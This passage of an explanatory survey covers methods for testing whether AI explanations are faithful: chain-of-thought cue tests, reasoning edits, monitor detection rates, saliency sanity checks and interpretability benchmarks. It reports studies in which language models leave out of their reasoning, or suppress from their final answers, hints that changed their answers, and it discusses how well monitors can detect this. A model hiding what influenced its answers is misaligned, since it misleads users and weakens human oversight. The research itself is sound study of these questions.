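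DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. In another study that Young cites, the same model acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model therefore has no single rate, but across the studies, models often leave out a cue that changed their answer.

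Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap could also arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, users who read only the answer are left uninformed.

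### Editing the reasoning

A cue test shows whether the text mentions one particular influence, but not whether the answer depends on the text. To find that out, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately.
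- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots.
- They had another model reword the beginning, then let the original model continue.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written reasoning clearly influenced its answer.

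The table shows how much this varied between tasks. The last two columns give roughly the share of edits that changed the answer, averaged over every place the edit could be made.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
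| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

If edits to the written reasoning almost never change the answer, the model probably doesn't need that reasoning. On ARC Easy, it was right 96% of the time without any. The reasoning could still be accurate, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A model could settle on an answer at once and then correctly describe why. But the description doesn't have to be correct, because a wrong one would have led to the same answer.

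If editing the reasoning changes the answer, that is better evidence that the text matters, but the text may still omit something that influenced the answer. If someone edited the sentence about the Hohokam and their mounds, the model might well go back to "Mississippian", although it only wrote that sentence because of the professor. The reasoning would then pass the editing test, but it would still fail the cue test because it doesn't mention the professor.

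The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden message in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the larger model. They interpret this as less faithful reasoning in larger models, though the larger model may have needed the text less.

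Changing how a model reasons can make its answers depend more on its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Mistakes inserted into this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than mistakes inserted into an ordinary chain of thought.

Most of these tests give one result for a whole text or a whole model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that such tests don't show what individual steps contribute, and cites evidence that models often keep reasoning long after the answer is settled. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes corrupting single steps while recording the model's internal activations. This could help distinguish a step that the model relies on from one that merely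 disturbs the output when changed.

### Whether an omission makes the text unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short explanation in words leaves things out. Their own cue test flagged at least 80% of the changed answers from three small models as unfaithful. They then checked the flagged texts in other ways.

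Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the reasoning evidently mattered in those cases. However, a prompt with dots in place of reasoning is unusual input, like a film review with most of its words masked, and the answer could change because of that alone.

They also used a method that trains a model to forget one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer without writing out its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the flagged texts that the method could assess contained a step that mattered to the answer. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text also changes the scores substantially, so some of these results may be side effects of the forgetting.

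Their best evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect in two. Let *x* be the plain prompt and *x_h* the prompt with the hint, let *c* and *c_h* be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big].$$

The first adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The second removes the hint from the prompt but keeps the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 30% with only the hint and 50% with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three datasets, even though they used only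 reasoning that did not mention the hint.

This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the Hohokam. The sentence about mounds may have pushed the model towards "Hohokam", but a reader can't learn from it that the answer would have been different without the professor, so the incomplete explanation can mislead them as much as a false one.

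Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model with 16 texts, which they take as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete. But a 13% chance per text is enough to give an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentions the hint, so somebody who reads a single text would still usually find no mention of it.

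The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Zaman and Srivastava report that the judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. However, only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint. If these figures come from the same sample, the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the texts without a mention. At that rate, a set of 16 independent texts without a mention would have at least one flagged 83% of the time. The judge can't have been this unreliable for every hint, because the chance of at least one flag hardly rose with *k* for the black squares and the tags. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

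### What a reader can still detect

METR asks whether someone reading the reasoning can tell that the model used a clue, even if the model doesn't say so. The researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. They kept only problems that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts, and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

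When a clue was too hard to work out without written reasoning, the models almost always showed their work. In 21,272 such runs, METR found three where a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR counts a text as faithful in this relaxed sense even if it misstates where the numbers came from. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that it saw the numbers in a dream and still count as faithful if it wrote out the calculation.

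Another language model then read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues simple enough to need no reasoning. Detection was much better than the low rates of acknowledgment would suggest.

A detector's alarms are also less reliable when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, there would be almost four false alarms for every correct one. The runs without clues also came from easier problems, so the detector may partly have picked up signs that the model was struggling, rather than clue use. METR had also instructed the models to use the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often.

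METR expects that simple influences, such as the effect of an applicant's ethnicity on the assessment of a CV or of a user's opinion on an answer, may not show up in the written reasoning. Cue tests mostly cover such influences, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A model can favor the professor's answer without writing out any steps, as it would have to for a long calculation. The detection rates may also not apply to newer models, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor.

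### Similar wording

Comparing texts would take much less compute than rerunning a model with cues and edits. One might extend the prediction assumption to words and assume that if two chains of thought are nearly the same, the model reached both answers in the same way.

In the television problem, changing 24% to 20% in the sentence "24% of them own at least four TVs" led the model to another answer. The two versions still share seven of nine distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Lanham and colleagues also give a harmless paraphrase, in which "Light and sound are both forms of energy that travel in waves" becomes "Light and sound are both waves of energy". Its Jaccard index is only 0.67, so by this measure the mistake is a smaller change than the paraphrase.

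A better measure of meaning would fix this example, but it still wouldn't show what caused an answer. A model that was mistaken about the archaeology could write the same sentence about the Hohokam as one that was following the professor. Conversely, the two responses that Chua and Evans quote have little in common, since one defers to the professor and the other discusses mounds and maize, but the professor's opinion changed the answer in both.

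Text similarity does not appear to be an established test of faithfulness, but researchers use it for related purposes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites chains of thought to make them less useful for training rival models. To show that the rewriting preserves meaning, it compares another language model's representations of the two versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.950, compared with 0.889 for summaries. This supports the claim that the rewritten text says much the same as the original, but the original may have left out what decided the answer.

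*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) instead compares the steps within one text to check for contradictions. It presents this as a way to assess the text without assuming it is faithful. Avoiding that assumption is sensible, because a model can defend the professor's answer without contradicting itself.

Similarity can still help as part of a cue test. If a cue changes the answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same, the cue probably affected the answer directly rather than through that reasoning. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiments of Turpin and colleagues roughly as comparisons that hold the reasoning approximately constant while the cue varies. The evidence that the cue had an influence comes from adding it and watching the answer change. The similarity score only helps to show which route the influence took, and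 a single changed number in the reasoning could be enough to make it wrong.

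## Tests that an explanation should survive

Cue tests work only on written reasoning, and worst-case KL divergence works only on models and stand-ins that output probabilities. Researchers can run more basic checks on almost any explanation. They can test whether it changes when they swap the model for one that has learned nothing, whether it identifies a planted mechanism, whether it holds for every nearby input, and whether it predicts what the model will do next.

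### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a network has learned should look different if the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmaps in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

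Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer would have no reason to doubt these heatmaps.

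Whether integrated gradients passed the randomisation test depended on the similarity score. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap, and the heatmap still resembled the original by both SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values. But when they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

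Integrated gradients can give similar absolute attributions for unrelated networks because, when the reference image is black, it multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel values. Suppose an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, of which 150 are not black. The other 634 get an attribution of zero whatever the gradient is. If two networks had unrelated random gradients, their absolute attributions would therefore have a top-150 overlap of 100% and a Spearman correlation of about 0.99. If the signs were kept, the expected correlation would be 0.

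Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence too. A program that scattered dots over the image, using the network's weights to decide where, would pass easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a less contrived case, in which a map changes because random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. Low similarity after randomisation only shows that the highlighted regions depend on the weights, though *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes it as a sign that those regions are what its model sees. Plain gradients pass the test, yet attackers can rearrange them at will.

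### Labels for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they showed a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

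Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model the scores overlapped. In a control experiment, the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance, so the scoring method does give low scores when there is nothing to label.

The labels for a random network may well be correct. Suppose a representation *x* mixes a few active features *z* of the text, so that *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a mixture of the same features. An SAE can therefore find real properties of the text in a network that has learned nothing. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks amplify this structure, though the researchers leave open whether preserving or amplifying it matters more.

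The entropy of the tokens that activate each feature separated the trained network from the random ones better than the label scores did. This entropy is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and 2.08 if it responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained network but stayed low in the random ones, so many of the random networks' features amounted to "this token is present". High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, however, because the control with random vectors had high entropy in every layer.

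The experiment covers one family of models and one collection of text. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They mention earlier research in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random networks. Their explanation is that the useful concepts in chess, unlike words in a text, need not appear sparsely in the input.

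### Many random networks instead of one

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity, because their analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general safeguard against the same kind of mistake. The researcher calculates a score *T* for how well the explanation fits the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on *B* random networks, and computes

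$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with a score of at least } T\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The lowest possible *p* with 100 random networks is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

Each experiment in the paper compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

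In the remaining experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model, Pythia-160M, had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the last layer. The model seems to build up some knowledge of geography, but someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would greatly overestimate how much of it the layers had computed.

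Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of a representation as possible comparisons, and notes that each tests something different. A rotation mixes the neurons, so it suits a claim about a single neuron. It would be useless for a linear probe, which works just as well after a rotation, so every rotated copy would tie with the original and *p* would always be 1.

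Even a tiny *p* only shows that training put the information there. The model may never use it.

### Recovering a planted answer

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they built the network to work in a known way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, for this purpose. They start from a short program with named intermediate values and assign each value to a component of the network. During training, they copy a component's activation from one input into a run on another. The network is trained to give the output that the program would give if the corresponding value had been copied. If the component has no assigned value, the network is trained to keep its output unchanged.

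Researchers can score a circuit-finding method by testing it on a network with a planted circuit. If the planted circuit has 10 of the network's 100 components, and the method returns 12 components, of which 9 are correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Twelve components picked at random would include 1.2 correct ones on average.

InterpBench's networks resemble ordinary ones in that training sets their weights. Older test networks came from a compiler that translated a program directly into weights, which made them very sparse. But InterpBench's training also suppresses every route to the output outside the planted circuit, and ordinary networks often have backup routes. Failure on these networks is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence of how well it will do on GPT-2.

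*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a backup route, in which a network copies its input to two components and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing either component alone matches the network on every input, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. As in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, changing one component on its own exposes the problem, but in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

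Planting an answer in the data is easier than planting it in the network, but the test is less conclusive. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial data, such as *y* = *x*₁ sin(*x*₂) with extra features that do not affect *y*. After training, they made one of the irrelevant features follow the network's output and checked whether LIME, SHAP and two other methods now attributed importance to it. For pictures of simple shapes, the added feature was a bright pixel in the corner, and several methods highlighted it.

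Tan and colleagues count highlighting the pixel as a mistake because the pixel appeared only after the network was trained. But the network never learned to ignore such a pixel, so the pixel could still change the output. Switching it on and off would show whether it does, and if so, highlighting it is correct.

Testing a score on a model whose correct explanation is known can also reveal a fault in the score. Tan and colleagues penalise an explanation when its attributions change in step with the model's output. In a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the exact contribution of feature *j* is *w_j x_j*, and changing *x_j* changes this contribution and the output by the same amount. The correlation is perfect, so by their formula this exact explanation can't score below 0.71 on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst. They also propose a repair that lowers the score by 1.8% on average, but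 this reduction is hard to interpret if a correct explanation can score badly.

### Certificates for heatmaps

A certificate is a proof that holds for every input in a stated set, like the bounds Ladner and Althoff calculated for sparse autoencoders. Randomized smoothing can give certificates for much larger networks than a verifier can handle, because it needs only the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input.

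Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) used random smoothing to certify which pixels stay among the most important in a heatmap. A simple version works as follows. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, compute a heatmap for each, and give every pixel a score *p*, the share of copies in which it was among the top pixels. If the image moves by an ℓ₂ distance *d*, the new score *p′* must satisfy

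$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;p'\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The noisy copies of two nearby images come from largely overlapping distributions, so something that happens often for one image cannot be rare for the other.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two pixels have scores of 0.9 and 0.2. If the image moves by 0.2, the first score stays above 0.68 and the second stays below 0.49, so their order can't change. The guarantee lasts until *d* reaches about 0.265. No attack within that distance can reverse the two pixels, however clever it is. (In practice, the scores are estimates from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.)

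The protection this gives depends on the distance measure. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.265 allows a single brightness value to change by 68 steps out of 255. But if all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image change equally, each can move by less than a fifth of one step. Ghorbani and colleagues let every value change by 8 steps, so the total change can be up to 46 times the certified radius.

The certificate also covers only the averaged heatmap, which smoothing can make less faithful. Even a constant heatmap would get a certificate for any distance.

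### Revealing more of the input

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) certify another property, that revealing a limited number of extra patches of an image does not change the prediction. Suppose a few patches of a photograph are presented as enough for the prediction "bird". This explanation is misleading if revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "aeroplane". Distance is therefore measured by the number of extra patches, not by changes in brightness.

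To get a guarantee, they run the classifier on many copies in which each revealed patch survives with probability λ, and average the results. An extra patch can only matter in the copies that keep it, so it changes the average score of any class by at most λ. If the top class leads by a margin *g*, the prediction is safe for any *r* extra patches as long as

$$r<\frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

With a margin of 0.6, the explanation is guaranteed to survive any two additional patches if λ = 1/8, but it has no guarantee for even one if λ = 1/2. A strong guarantee therefore requires a classifier that still works when most of the picture is missing.

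Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, estimate the share of additions that are harmless instead of requiring all of them to be. Their method works on the original classifier, without averaging. By a standard inequality, testing 150 random additions is enough to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence.

A test showing that most ways of revealing hidden patches leave the prediction unchanged is useful to someone worried about accidents, but not to someone facing an attacker. There are 230,300 ways to reveal four of 50 hidden patches. If 99% of them leave the prediction unchanged, the other 2,303 change it, and the attacker needs only one of those.

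### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that describes how a model works should help predict what the model does in situations nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 270 small transformers that judge whether strings of parentheses are properly nested, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could answer perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings such as "))((" reveal which rule a network learned, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

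The forecast of how a network would handle unfamiliar strings had to come from familiar strings alone. Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on the others. In some heads, attention at the end of the string distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

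They then compared this forecast with two others on networks held back for testing. One used five general attention statistics unrelated to nesting, and the other used only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay, which keeps weights small). The table gives the probability that each forecast ranks a nesting network above a non-nesting one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast based on | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
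|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when the forecaster had already seen networks with those settings, but they were nearly useless otherwise. Attention remained useful for prediction under new settings, but the meaningless statistics predicted slightly better than the pattern people can understand. Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation was right.

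In a second experiment, 79 transformers turned English statements into questions, and the forecast was again based on whether a network had one kind of attention head. Of the networks with the head, 76% followed the grammatical rule rather than a shortcut based on word order. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the networks did so, which makes the head modestly useful for the forecast.

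### When the pattern is not the cause

Li and colleagues also ablated the attention by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, networks that have them should follow it less after the ablation. This happened in networks with heads that always attend to the positions that break the rule. But networks with heads that attend to those positions only if the string also ends on one followed the rule more closely. In the question experiment, ablating the heads changed almost nothing.

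However, the surprising result for parentheses appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The forecast uses their behaviour on familiar strings, and when the heads are sorted that way, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were of the second type on familiar strings consistently attended to the rule-breaking positions on unfamiliar ones.

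On familiar strings, ablating the heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly matter. Tests on familiar strings would have been even more misleading for some one-layer networks. Of the 30 trained without weight decay, 18 classified unfamiliar strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a rule that none of them used on familiar strings.

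Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even when the pattern used to predict it does not cause it. In medicine, a symptom can identify a disease without causing it. But their forecast relies on comparing hundreds of similar networks, the largest with 19 million parameters, and it classifies a whole network without explaining any single output. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) regard successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, since a curve fitted to past results can predict the next one without explaining it.

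### What attributions cannot predict

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that prediction can fail completely for one group of attribution methods. Their theorem covers attributions that are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the reference data, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method meets certain intuitive requirements for broad classes of models.

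Under these assumptions, attributions can't answer some simple questions about a model's behaviour near an input any better than guessing. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and is 0 at the reference income of 0 and 1 at the applicant's income of 1. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1. The attribution is the same whether the score keeps rising beyond her income or peaks there and falls, so she can't learn from it whether earning slightly more would raise her score.

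Now suppose she answers "yes, it would help" with probability *q* when the attribution is 1. She is right with probability *q* if the score rises and 1 − *q* if it falls. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, fair or not. Linearity extends the argument to models with several features.

The theorem concerns the worst case within a class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is useless for a typical network. Its conclusion can also fail if the class is small. If the applicant knew the score was linear in income, she could infer from an attribution of 1 that the score rises by 1 for every unit of income. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Away from the peak, she could use a gradient to tell whether the score would rise or fall, though only for very small changes in income.

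Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In the example, the applicant could query the model once, at an income of 1.1, to learn whether that raise would help.
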